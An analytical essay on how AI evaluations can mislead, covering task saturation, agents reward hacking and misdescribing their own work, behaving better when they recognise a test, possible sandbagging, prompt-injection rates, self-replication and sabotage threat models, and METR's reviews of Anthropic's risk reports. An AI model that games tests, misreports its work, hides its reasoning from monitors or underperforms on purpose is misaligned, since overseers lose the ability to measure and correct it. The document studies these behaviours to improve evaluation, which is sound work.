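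Some capabilities are dangerous even at a low success rate. Suppose a model completes a hacking task in one run out of six. If attempts are independent and failures have no consequences for the attacker, ten attempts give an 84% chance of at least one success. The model's average score would make it look unreliable, but a criminal willing to keep trying could still use it effectively.

Evaluators can learn more from a model's failure if they try harder to make it succeed. If the score barely rises when they test several scaffolds and triple the computing budget, they have some reason to think it is close to the model's limit, but not if it is still rising when the budget runs out. In a short research update in METR's *Notes*, Tom Cunningham surveys ways of comparing agents as spending on them changes. A developer that uses failed tests to argue that its model cannot do something dangerous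 should publish this kind of comparison, because a score at one budget can't support that argument.

### Saturation

A test is saturated when its hardest tasks no longer separate the best models. Two models that solve every task get the same score, even if one is far more capable. As a test nears saturation, the estimate of a model's capability depends on a handful of very hard tasks, and a fault in one of them can change the estimate noticeably.

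This happened to METR's collection within weeks of its expansion. In its progress report for February, METR (2026) described the enlarged collection as "now nearly saturated". In May METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, along with a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. A measurement above that limit is good evidence that a model can do long tasks, but a poor estimate of how long those tasks can be. Two such measurements therefore can't support a claim that one model is twice as capable as the other.

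Evaluators can respond to saturation by building harder tasks, as METR did for its November update, but this takes time and the new tasks can saturate too. They should therefore decide in advance the task length beyond which their measurements are unreliable. Because METR gave a limit of 16 hours, readers knew which of its figures to distrust while it worked on new tasks.

### Cheating on tasks

An agent can get a high score by exploiting a weakness in the scoring program without doing the work. Researchers call this reward hacking. The score is then too high as a measure of capability, but the cheating is useful evidence of propensity.

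peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, measured this on an unfinished benchmark that gives models opportunities to cheat. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs on average, and Opus 5.5 in about 30%. At first peralice suspected that the automatic graders were accusing Fable wrongly, since its explanations sounded honest. A closer look showed that Fable had misdescribed its own solutions. These are quick, tentative experiments, but they illustrate why an evaluator can't rely on a model's account of its work.

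METR uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to find suspicious runs, and several people then review the flagged runs and correct the scores. How an evaluator scores cheating can change the result considerably. In a hypothetical set of 100 runs on four-hour tasks, 50 are honest successes, 20 are cheats and 30 are failures. The success rate is 50% if the evaluator counts cheats as failures and 70% if it counts them as successes. With the curve used earlier, counting them as successes raises the 50% horizon from 4 hours to more than 9.

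Counting cheats as successes can overstate an agent's capability, but counting them all as failures can understate it, because an agent that cheated might have managed the task honestly if the shortcut had not been there. It is better to fix the scoring program and run the task again. Until then, an evaluator can publish the result under both rules so readers can see how much of the score is in doubt.

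### Evaluation awareness

A model that recognises a test may behave differently than in ordinary use. In the same experiments, peralice took a task on which Fable 5.2 tended to cheat and added one sentence before the instructions, saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%. The rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, hardly changed, from 57% to 53%.

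This is strong evidence that the sentence affected Fable 5.2 on that task. It doesn't give the model's cheating rate in ordinary work. Even without the sentence, Fable may have suspected in some runs that it was being tested, in which case 34% could be too low.

Other measurements suggest that newer models recognise tests more often. In November 2026 Uzay Girit, Kaivu Hariharan and Leni Shor reported in METR's *Notes* on using AI agents to examine 19 alignment tests, which look for misbehaviour, and 36 capability tests. Recent models were increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because the surroundings looked fake or the opportunity to misbehave looked planted. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses figures from Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of transcripts from automated audits of Mythos 5.2's behaviour,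 a judge model found that awareness of a test had shaped a real choice by the model, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5.

As cheema points out, Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how Mythos's awareness of being tested changed its behaviour. Without one, readers can't tell how far to discount the audit. If the model behaved better in 43% of transcripts because it suspected a test, its good conduct there is weak evidence about ordinary use. If the awareness usually had a harmless effect, such as the model mentioning that the situation looked artificial, readers can discount the audit less.

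One remedy is to make tests more realistic. *AutoHoney*, a study on Google DeepMind's research site, placed opportunities to misbehave in four real codebases and tested whether models took them. The researchers first gave the models conflicting goals, so the results don't show how often ordinary models scheme. Models usually schemed less when they recognised the test, though some still took the opportunities. Good behaviour from a model that suspects a test is therefore hard to interpret, but bad behaviour still counts against it.

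Evaluators can also gather evidence outside tests. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026), OpenAI monitors its models during training and internal use, and runs auditing agents that search for misbehaviour. Outside evaluators need access to the company's systems to do most of this.

A model's awareness that it is being tested affects alignment tests more than capability tests. A model that recognizes a programming exam still has to write a working program, so its awareness makes the score misleading only if the model changes how hard it tries.

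### Deliberate underperformance

A model might hold back in a capability test because it expects a high score to lead to new restrictions or a delayed release. The failure would look ordinary to the evaluator, who might conclude that the model was safe. The other threats can occur without the model holding back. A saturated test can mislead even when the model is trying its best, and a model that cheats is trying to score higher.

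None of the experiments described above showed a model hiding an ability. The change in Fable's behaviour was that it cheated less, and Anthropic's audit figures concern choices in general. Still, the results make deliberate underperformance more plausible, because a model can hold back selectively only if it can recognise a test. If it can also tell alignment tests from capability tests, it could behave well in the first kind and do badly in the second.

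Evaluators can look for underperformance by changing the apparent stakes. In an invented example, a model solves 70% of 50 two-hour tasks that look like customers' work, but only 40% of 50 similar tasks when told that a high score will delay its release. Chance would rarely produce a gap that large. But the comparison would miss a model that held back in both conditions, or one that recognised the warning as part of an experiment.

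Evaluators can also compare results from different settings. If agents built on a model regularly complete a kind of work for customers that the model fails in tests, the evaluator should distrust the test. An unusual pattern of errors, such as solving hard tasks while failing easier ones of the same kind, is weaker evidence of underperformance, because models' abilities are often uneven. These checks, like the further training described earlier, require time and access, so an evaluator with a few days and a standard connection to the model may be unable to rule out underperformance.

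### Clean tasks and messy work

Even a genuine score comes from tasks that are tidier than most real work. METR's older tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and results that a program can check, while most jobs depend on other people and on unwritten knowledge. Someone familiar with a project would be faster than a newcomer, so METR compares its two-hour tasks to what a new employee or freelancer could do in two hours.

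Passing an automatic check is also a lower standard than being useful. METR's researchers looked at recent agents' code that had passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a well-known programming benchmark. They reported in METR's *Notes* in March 2026 that the software's maintainers would have rejected roughly half of it.

Results can differ even more between fields. According to Kwa, horizons in mathematics are fairly similar to those in software, but for tasks that involve using a computer by sight they are 40 to 100 times shorter. Epoch AI found a clear acceleration in several measures of AI capability after reasoning models appeared in 2024, but warned that it might not extend beyond programming and mathematics. Developers can easily train models on work that a program can check, so models tend to do better on benchmarks of such work.

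Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, makes the strongest case against reading METR's chart as a guide to real work. He compares it with figures that OpenAI and Google published about their internal tasks. At 80% success, METR-style horizons were 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal figure for the same models and 41 times longer than Google's. For the best models of September 2026, he puts the METR-style horizon at 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's. This implies 80% horizons of about 12 minutes for OpenAI's tasks and 9 minutes for Google's.

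These ratios exaggerate the difference in skill. Naam estimated horizons from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, rather than using METR's measurements directly. More importantly, an 80% horizon is extremely sensitive to tasks that models fail for reasons unrelated to length, such as missing permissions or impossible requests.

The model in the earlier table shows how sensitive the 80% horizon is to impossible tasks. On clean tasks, its 80% horizon is one hour. If 15% of real tasks are impossible for such reasons, the model must succeed on 94% of the others to reach 80% overall, and its horizon falls to 15 minutes, even though its skill hasn't changed. If 19% are impossible, its 80% horizon falls to 3 minutes, while its 50% horizon falls only from 4 hours to about 2.5 hours. A comparison at 50% success would therefore be less sensitive to impossible tasks, which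 Naam discusses among the objections to his argument.

He is still right that a long horizon on METR's scale poorly predicts what a company can delegate. OpenAI reported in November that its models did worse on tasks from its employees than on METR's original tasks. Whether a failure comes from a lack of skill or a missing password matters little to the employee who has to find and repair it.

METR concedes much of this. Ten months before Naam wrote, Kwa said that people were overstating the precision of the measurements and drawing conclusions that the evidence didn't support. He stands by the long-run growth in time horizons for software and research tasks, but thinks the exact figure for any one model matters less. His defence is sound for the trend on METR's own tasks, but it doesn't show that models are improving at the same rate on messy work. Only repeated measurements of their performance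 on that work could show that.

### From a skill to a harmful act

How much the messiness matters depends on the danger. Some harmful work has clear results, as clean tasks do. An attacker looking for a software flaw, whether a person or an AI agent, can check whether an attack works on a private copy. Scores on automatically checked hacking tasks are therefore fairly good evidence of how well an agent can find flaws. They are weaker evidence of how well it can choose a victim or stay unnoticed in a network where people are looking for intruders.

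A complete attack also requires success at several steps. An agent that completes each of five stages with 80% probability will complete all five only 33% of the time. Three independent attempts would raise the chance of at least one complete success to 70%, but in a defended network the first failure may alert the victim and end the attack. A test that lets the agent start afresh each time does not account for this risk.

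A score can also understate the danger. METR measures agents working alone, while a criminal can supply missing information and take over when an agent gets stuck. If a person handled one of the five stages reliably, the chance of completing the attack would rise from 33% to 41%. An agent with a modest score could still be dangerous if its user knows where it usually fails.

The link between skill and effect is even weaker when the danger is that AI will speed up AI research. If coding took 40% of a researcher's time and agents reduced that to zero, the researcher would work about 1.7 times as fast, however long the agents' time horizon became. If checking the agents' code took up a tenth of the researcher's original time, the figure would fall to 1.4. Kwa makes the related point that converting a time horizon into a research speed-up requires knowing how long people spend writing instructions,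 waiting and checking results.

Evaluators can measure the combined performance of people and models in randomised trials, which compare participants who are given a model with others who work without it. Luca Righetti of METR helped run one in biology and published five lessons from it in METR's *Notes*. A trial in which novices with a model did better at laboratory work would be much stronger evidence of danger than a high score on a written chemistry test. It would not show whether they could obtain the materials for a weapon and finish one without attracting attention.

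## Repeated surveys of many developers' models

In these surveys, evaluators run the same tests on models from several developers and repeat them as new models appear. The repeated results can show how fast capabilities are changing and how developers compare, which a single result from one model cannot. They also help evaluators judge whether a sudden jump is real.

Much of the gain comes from keeping the tasks the same. Suppose an old model solves 35 of 70 tasks and a new one solves 43. If the models were tested on different sets of tasks, the jump would be weak evidence of improvement, because two equally capable models would differ by at least this much about one time in six. If they were tested on the same 70 tasks, an evaluator can look at the tasks on which their results differ. Say the new model solved ten that the old one failed, and failed two that the old one solved. Equally capable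 models would produce a split at least this lopsided only about one time in 26.

A series also gives evaluators old models to retest. If an old model does much better than it did a year ago, the test has probably changed, and a new model's high score may have the same cause.

### Two years of British results

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers tests of more than 30 frontier systems since November 2023. The government published it on 18 December 2025, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025). These are some of its main results:

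| Test | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber tasks for someone with one to three years' experience | Under 9% solved (late 2023) | 50% solved (2025) |
| Length of cyber task that models complete half the time | Under 10 minutes (early 2023) | Over an hour (mid-2025) |
| Software tasks that take a human at least an hour | Under 5% solved (late 2023) | Over 40% solved (mid-2025) |
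| Simplified steps towards self-replication | Under 5% solved (early 2023) | Over 60% solved (summer 2025) |
| Open-ended biology questions | 40% below experts' score (2022) | 60% above experts' score (2025) |
| Expert time needed to defeat safeguards against biological misuse | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours, for a model released six months later |

The biology result is less dramatic than it sounds. Experts with PhDs or similar experience scored 38% on these difficult questions, so a score 60% higher is about 61%. In a trial, non-experts who used frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory protocol for recovering a virus as people who had only the internet (95% interval 2.8 to 7.9). If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, 4.7 times the odds would mean a success rate of about 54%. The models the institute tested still couldn't reliably design a plasmid, a small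 ring of DNA, from start to finish.

The self-replication figure covers 11 of the institute's 20 tests of the skills a model would need to copy itself across the internet. The best models were good at obtaining money and computing power in these simplified tests, but struggled to install a copy on another machine and keep it running. These results are not evidence that a model would try to copy itself. The institute also searched more than 2,700 records of past tests for cases where a model reasoned about deliberately doing badly, and found none. The rule of three would put the rate of such cases below about 0.1%, although the automated monitor would miss any model that did not write down its intention.

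The safeguard result compares only two models, and a different pair could have shown no progress. The institute's testers found a way past the safeguards of every system they examined, and basic attacks worked on some recent ones. More capable models were hardly any better protected, since differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance to attack. The 40-fold increase shows that a developer can make its safeguards much harder to defeat, but it doesn't show that developers in general have done so.

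The report doesn't name models or companies in its own test results because the institute wanted to describe trends without ranking anyone. A business choosing a model can't find out which one failed in ten minutes, and a researcher can't check a score against the developer's system card. The institute also withholds details of its most dangerous tests to prevent misuse, which is reasonable but leaves outsiders unable to judge how hard those tests are.

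### Newer British figures

The UK AI Security Institute's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* announced a plan for regular editions. The institute has since published newer figures in separate posts, which do name models. The most important revision is to the doubling time of the time horizon for cyber tasks. The report estimated it at about eight months, but *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the institute's estimate was 4.7 months by February 2026. Task length grows about 2.8-fold a year at the first rate and about 5.9-fold at the second. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then outperformed both trends.

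The two estimates cover different periods. The report's chart goes back to early 2023, while the 4.7-month figure describes progress since late 2024, when reasoning models appeared. Progress was clearly faster in the later period, but the change from eight months to 4.7 doesn't mean that progress became nearly twice as fast between November and February.

The newer trend does not depend on any single model. Leaving out one model at a time gave estimates between 4.1 and 5.0 months. METR's results on software tasks imply a similar figure, 4.2 months. This agreement is useful support because the tasks differ, but the institute used METR's method, so a flaw in the method could affect both estimates.

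The institute found it harder to measure the newest models. Only six of its tasks take a human eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time. A later version of the same model completed one of the institute's two simulated networks in six of ten attempts and the other, which no model had completed before, in three. A survey that records only a model's name would miss this improvement between versions.

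In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute also compared closed models with open-weight models, which anyone can download. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the best open models 4 to 7 months behind in hacking, compared with 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. The Trends Report's earlier figure of 4 to 8 months is not directly comparable, because it came from general benchmarks and METR's tasks.

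### Turning scores into a verdict

Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation, goes further and combines its results into a measure of risk. Its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform tracks models from 15 developers, including OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, and gives each model a capability score, a safety score and a "Risk Index" in each of four areas. Its first report covered the third quarter of 2025. Over the previous year, the highest index of any model rose by 31% for cyberattacks, 38% for biological risks, 17% for chemical risks and 50% for loss of control.

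Nobody has established how an index relates to actual harm, so a 50% rise in the index cannot be read as a 50% rise in the chance of a disaster. A combined score can also hide what has changed. Suppose an index multiplies a model's capability score by the share of harmful requests it answers. A model that scores 40 and answers half of them has an index of 20, and so does a model that scores 80 and answers a quarter. But a criminal who got past the second model's refusals would have a much better tool.

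This matters for one of Concordia's main findings, that risk from OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude models stayed low and stable in all four areas. The models' capabilities rose over the same period, so good safety scores presumably kept the index down. The British institute defeated the safeguards of every system it tested, so the finding is more reassuring about casual misuse than about a determined attacker. Readers should look at the two component scores before the index.

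*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2025) instead sorts models into zones. It covers 18 models and seven kinds of risk. A "yellow line" is an early warning indicator, and a "red line" marks an intolerable level of danger. Models below the yellow line are in the green zone and suitable for routine use. Those in the yellow zone need stronger precautions and controlled release. A model in the red zone should not be developed or deployed further until its developer has reduced the risk. Yellow lines resemble developers' early warning thresholds, except that an outside laboratory sets them.

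No model crossed a red line, and none crossed the yellow line for cyberattacks or uncontrolled AI research. Most were in the yellow zone for persuasion, and some reasoning models were in it for self-replication or scheming. For biology and chemistry, the laboratory could not rule out that most models belonged in the yellow zone, and reporting that uncertainty is better than classifying a doubtful result as green.

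The laboratory's summary extends the verdict to "all recent frontier AI models", but testing 18 models can't support a claim that broad. The selection closed on 10 July 2025 and included some very small models. Both Anthropic models were from its middle tier, Sonnet, and OpenAI's only reasoning model was the small o4-mini. A more capable model that wasn't tested could have crossed a line.

The laboratory changed some of its tests in a later version, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026). The 2025 section on uncontrolled AI research tested for models that appear to follow their developer's aims while secretly pursuing others, while the 2026 section examines how agents can go wrong as they expand their own memory and tools. If a model moved from green to yellow between the versions, the change in tests might be the only reason.

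### Ranking models by how often they cheat

The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched on 1 December 2026, names every model. It has 17 benchmarks and 78 reports on individual models. One benchmark measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Among 20 models, the rate ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

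*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives an interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, whose measured rate was 4.1%. The interval is wide enough that the order of the leading models could easily change in another round of tests, but the gap between 4.1% and 62.8% is far too large to be due to chance.

Models with the same average can also behave very differently. A model that always cheats in one scenario and never in the other 24 has a rate of 4%, and so does a model that cheats 4% of the time in all 25. The first model's developer may be able to fix a specific fault. Faisal reports that Gray Swan publishes results for each environment, which should help readers tell these cases apart.

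Other tests of cheating give different rates and rankings, so neither carries over reliably from one test to another. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports rates from 7.8% to 14.1% for five models on the British institute's cyber tasks. Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 tied at 4.1% in Gray Swan's test, but Opus cheated about three times as often as Fable in peralice's unfinished benchmark.

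This is partly because evaluators count different things. Gray Swan's count includes cases where an agent reaches a goal in a way that undermines the goal's purpose. The UK AI Security Institute counts actions that the rules prohibit or that go outside the task's stated scope, and describes its rates as lower bounds because its automated monitor may miss some cases. NIST warned that its counts of cheating show what its tool detected and are not "an absolute claim about the behavior of any model". The test setup also matters. Anthropic has acknowledged that its audits may show differences between models partly because they failed to find the situation most likely to make each model misbehave.

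Planting shortcuts in test tasks makes it possible to detect cheating more reliably. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) builds them into programming tasks so that a program can automatically detect when an agent uses one. This removes much of the dispute over what counts as cheating, although an agent might still cheat in other ways.

The best model on one benchmark may not be the best on another. Gray Swan also tests prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon did best, with a 2.3% chance of a successful attack within 15 different attempts, while Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL had a 94.3% chance. If attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, these figures would imply success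 rates of about 0.16% and 17% per attempt. Nemotron's rate is therefore about 40 times Argon's over 15 attempts, but would be more than 100 times Argon's for a single attempt. Under the same assumptions, the chance of at least one successful attack on Argon would rise to about 14% after 100 attempts.

Gray Swan keeps its test questions private so that developers can't train on them. This protects the trend across surveys but prevents outsiders from checking the questions. Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest. It also sells private evaluations to AI developers, so a developer it ranks poorly may also be a customer.

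### A synthesis of other people's findings

The *International AI Safety Report* assesses published research, including results from surveys like these, but does not run models through a common set of tests. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it, and an advisory panel from 30 countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD gives technical feedback. The panel does not endorse any particular policy.

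Shorter updates appear between editions. The International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (November 2025) covered technical safeguards and risk management. According to the law firm Trowers & Hamlins, the 2026 edition concentrated on emerging risks and added scenarios and forecasts, drawing on work by the OECD and the Forecasting Research Institute.

A synthesis can compare conflicting studies and explain why they disagree, which is difficult for an evaluator with only its own data. But repeating a finding does not strengthen it. If a synthesis, a ministry and a newspaper all cite the British institute's doubling time, there is still only one measurement. A synthesis is also only as current as its sources. One completed in January 2026 would have had to use the eight-month figure, which the institute replaced in February.

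### How a survey can create or hide a trend

Changing the mix of tasks can make better models look worse. Suppose a model solves 90% of easy tasks and 30% of hard ones. On a test with equal numbers of each, it scores 60%. Its successor solves 95% of the easy tasks and 40% of the hard ones, but by then 80% of the tasks are hard. The successor scores 51%, although it is better at both kinds. To keep new results comparable with old ones, the British institute used 70 of its 96 cyber tasks when it compared open and closed models.

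Better elicitation can create an apparent jump in capability. In one experiment for the Trends Report, two weeks of work on the scaffold and instructions raised the same model's score on cyber tasks by nearly 10 percentage points. For example, last year's model might have scored 40% and this year's 55% with an improved scaffold. If last year's model reaches 50% when the evaluator retests it with that scaffold, only 5 of the 15 points come from the new model.

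Keeping elicitation fixed avoids false jumps in measured capability but can hide real ones. For its cyber time horizons, the institute limits models to 2.5 million tokens (short pieces of text that a model reads or writes) per task. It allows up to 100 million in its simulated networks, and finds that recent models benefit most from a higher limit. The low limit therefore understates the newest models most, which flattens the trend. Evaluators can publish one series with fixed elicitation, for comparison over time, and another with their best current methods, to show what models can do. The institute did something similar for open-weight models when it repeated its comparison with all 96 tasks and 50 million tokens, and found that each open model still matched the same closed models.

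Charts can mislead even when the tests stay the same. The Trends Report plots the best score so far, which can never go down. If evaluators tested 30 equally capable models, each with a true success rate of 50% and a typical measurement error of 5 points, the best score so far would rise by chance to about 58% after ten models and 60% after 30. The gains in the Trends Report are much too large for this effect to explain, but a small rise in the line may be due to luck.

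Dates can cause the opposite error. For some models released before 2025, the institute tested an updated version but plotted the result at the original release date. This can make early models look better than they were and progress look slower than it was.

### Unreleased models, internal safeguards and absolute risk

These surveys mostly miss the newer models that developers use internally before release. If the length of cyber tasks that models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, a model that a developer uses privately for that long before release could complete tasks about twice as long as the public record suggests. The British institute gets access to some models before release, but its Trends Report covers only models released by October 2025.

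Testers also can't tell from a model's answers how its developer monitors or restricts its own agents. The institute sometimes receives a model with different safeguards from the public version, so even the safeguards it tests may not be the ones customers get.

A rate in a survey also does not measure the absolute risk, which depends on how people use the model and what a failure would damage. The rate may change when agents work together. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six frontier models and more than 20,000 agents. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate do it, and 94% did so when the teammate's cheat had been accepted. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. At those rates, about 6% of agents would cheat if one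 in ten had a cheating neighbour, and 23% would if half did.

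## Reviews of a developer's own risk argument

A developer can also write a risk report and have an independent evaluator judge whether its evidence supports its conclusion. The evaluator often reads an unredacted version and asks the developer for more evidence, but does little new testing. METR published five such reviews of Anthropic's reports between October 2025 and November 2026.

These reviews cover questions that surveys of many models can't. An argument about sabotage or internal safeguards depends on how the developer trained the model, what the model can access inside the company and what monitoring has caught. Outsiders can't learn these things by testing the model. The drawback is that the developer chooses the subject, frames the argument and supplies most of the evidence.

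A reviewer has to judge whether a developer's argument is sound separately from whether the model is dangerous. In 2025 Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4 could not carry out very complex plans, partly because attackers could easily trick it. METR replied that this was barely any evidence, since how easily a model is tricked has little to do with how capable it is. Losing this point made Anthropic's argument weaker, but Opus 4 was no more dangerous than before. A reviewer who rejects all of a developer's evidence has found only that the conclusion is unproven, and needs other evidence to decide whether it is false.

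| METR's review | What Anthropic wrote | METR on the argument | METR on the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Pilot sabotage report on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Mostly adequate, with three significant issues | Very low |
| March 2026 | Sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 | Several weak subclaims | Very low but not negligible |
| May 2026 | Automated research section of the February 2026 report | Inadequate | Very low |
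| October 2026 | Misalignment section of the August 2026 report | Methodology open to question | Low |
| November 2026 | Automated research section of the August 2026 report | Early warning threshold plausibly crossed | Low |

METR agreed with Anthropic about the level of risk in every review. Its agreement alone is weak evidence, because a lenient reviewer would have agreed too. METR's objections are more informative.

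### The pilot sabotage report

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) concerns Anthropic's argument that Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage. Anthropic examined nine ways in which a model might prepare the ground for a later catastrophe, such as hiding flaws in code, poisoning the training data of future models or copying itself out of the company. It also made three general claims about Opus 4:

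- it was unreliable at complex tasks that needed more than tens of minutes of autonomous work;
- it could not reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks on complex tasks;
- it was unlikely to have dangerous goals that stayed the same from one interaction to the next.

Starting on 20 August 2025, Anthropic gave a small METR team an unredacted draft of the report. It also shared a draft critique by its Alignment Stress-Testing Team, sample data from its alignment tests, and the evidence it used to decide that Opus 4 was below one of its autonomy thresholds. METR then sent Anthropic an "assurance checklist", a list of assumptions for the company to confirm or deny. One was that nobody had trained the model to silently reduce a relevant capability. Another was that training had not penalised the model for writing misaligned thoughts in its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before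 answering.

The assumption about penalties matters because Anthropic's monitoring relies partly on reading the model's chain of thought. If training penalizes a model for writing "I could cheat here", the model may learn to leave the sentence out and cheat anyway. Anthropic first answered that the training pressure on the chain of thought was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. An outsider with ordinary access to Opus 4 would have had little chance of discovering this.

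METR's main disagreement concerned the same weakness. METR thought Opus 4 could in theory be doing a good deal of "instinctual" misaligned reasoning that never appears in its written thoughts. A model may need to reason in writing to plan a long act of sabotage, but perhaps not to recognise a test and behave well in it. Anthropic's claim about hidden reasoning covered only complex tasks, so it could not rule this out. This weakened Anthropic's claim about the model's goals, because much of the evidence for it came from alignment tests that Opus 4 might have recognised.

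METR also doubted Anthropic's evidence that Opus 4 had not learned to conceal reward hacking. During training, Anthropic had penalised the hacks it caught, which could have taught the model either to stop hacking or to hide its hacks better. Anthropic pointed out that the hacks it caught in code and the mentions of hacking it caught in the chain of thought had declined at the same rate. It argued that the mentions would have declined faster if the model were learning concealment. METR did not think it obvious what rates to expect from a model learning to hide its hacks.

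In other experiments, auditors had found flaws in models that researchers had trained to misbehave. METR was not surprised, since those flaws were broad, common and easy to trigger. It thought the auditors' success was only weak evidence that Anthropic would catch a rare or sophisticated flaw.

METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion mainly because of Opus 4's limited abilities and experience with earlier models. This was reasonable in 2025, but an argument that relies on a model's limited abilities weakens as models become more capable. METR recommended that Anthropic develop ways to establish an upper bound on the abilities of models that can do tasks lasting tens or hundreds of hours. It also suggested that Anthropic record incidents more thoroughly and share them with reviewers, so that a report of finding nothing concerning would be stronger evidence.

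Anthropic changed its report considerably during the review. An earlier version of METR's review listed 17 minor issues and six significant ones, while the published version lists nine minor and three significant. METR calls an issue significant if it creates real uncertainty about a claim, and critical if it is likely to change the report's main conclusion. It found no critical issues. At METR's suggestion, Anthropic also added a public description of some redacted evidence about how Opus 4 differed from earlier models.

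METR's pilot review described the risk inconsistently, as "low" in its executive summary and "very low" in the body. This mattered later because Anthropic was treating these as different levels by August 2026.

### Claude Opus 4.6

METR began its next review in February 2026, when Anthropic shared an unredacted sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6. METR again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, and again thought that Anthropic had relied too heavily on its alignment tests. Opus 4.6 might have behaved well in those tests because it recognised that it was being tested. METR also knew of some minor misaligned behaviour that the tests had missed, and suspected there was more.

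METR added that it would have been less confident if Opus 4.6 had not already been in public use for weeks without major incidents or dramatic new displays of capability. This record is fair evidence about the model's capability but weak evidence about its aims. If Opus 4.6 had been far more capable than Anthropic believed, some of its many users would probably have noticed and said so. But successful sabotage is covert by definition, and a flaw hidden in a program might not cause damage for months.

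The evidence also came too late to inform the decision to release the model. A reviewer can use it to judge how dangerous Opus 4.6 was in March, but it doesn't show that Anthropic had good enough reasons in February. If a developer released ten models on weak arguments and one caused harm, a reviewer who waited a few weeks could correctly call the other nine safe, but the review would not have prevented the harm.

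### Why METR published two reviews of one report

Anthropic amended the Opus 4.6 report after METR criticised it. METR published separate reviews of the version it received on 11 February and the version it received on 3 March, with an appendix on the differences. It advised readers to use the first review because it "represents our review of the report as originally received." METR did the same in May for Anthropic's report on automated research.

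Readers can use the review of the amended version to learn whether Anthropic's current argument is sound. But that version is partly METR's work, so they need the review of the original to learn how well Anthropic assesses its own models. If a developer's draft contains ten serious errors and the developer corrects the eight that a reviewer finds, a review of the corrected version alone would list at most two errors and make the developer look careful. That impression would mislead readers of the developer's next report if nobody outside reviewed it, because it would probably contain about ten errors too.

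In the pilot, METR reviewed only the last version it received, so the public knows the number of earlier issues but not what most of them were. Publishing both reviews fixes this, but a developer that expects public criticism of its first draft might share drafts later, when the argument is harder to change. It might also take more care before sharing anything, which would be an improvement.

METR published its second reviews before Anthropic had updated the public reports, so the public could not yet read the amended drafts that METR had reviewed. METR expected the updated public versions to match those drafts in content and promised to publish another review if they differed in ways that affected its opinion.

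### An argument that failed

The May review is METR's harshest. In February 2026, Anthropic had argued that Opus 4.6 and Anthropic's less capable models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. METR concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported this claim.

Much of the problem was Anthropic's survey of its own staff about their use of the model. METR thought the results provided little evidence about the overall risk because few people had taken part, the answer options were too coarse, and the questions were poorly framed. METR's earlier research had also found that people struggle to answer questions of this kind accurately.

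A hypothetical survey shows how much these faults matter. A developer asks 20 employees whether its model could replace a junior researcher, and all 20 say no. By the calculation for clean runs, as many as 14% of all its researchers might still say yes. A yes-or-no question also hides how close the model is to replacing one. If the model instantly did 60% of every researcher's work and nobody had to check the results, research would go 2.5 times as fast, but all 20 employees could still truthfully answer no.

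METR similarly objected that Anthropic's overall argument concentrated on whether AI could fully automate research and missed the possibility that AI would greatly speed up AI research before it could do so. A developer whose research speeds up that much has less time to find and fix problems in each new model, even if people still direct all the work.

METR also found that Anthropic, in summarising the survey, had mistakenly counted one missing response to a question as a "no". In a small survey, such an error can make a result look unanimous when one answer is unknown, and an employee with doubts may be the one who leaves the question blank.

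METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion had it relied on Anthropic's evidence alone. It agreed because of evidence that had appeared since Opus 4.6 was released, including METR's own evaluations and the lack of public reports that the model had automated research in any key field. The lack of such reports is more convincing here than it was for sabotage, because a company that had automated its research would have little reason to attribute the result to something else. Many companies would want to advertise it, though a secretive one might not.

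METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* covers the version with Anthropic's planned amendments, and still found the conclusion inadequately supported. METR's agreement about the risk covered only Opus 4.6 and less capable models. It did not extend to Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model that METR put on its time-horizon chart that same month.

### A higher estimate of misalignment risk

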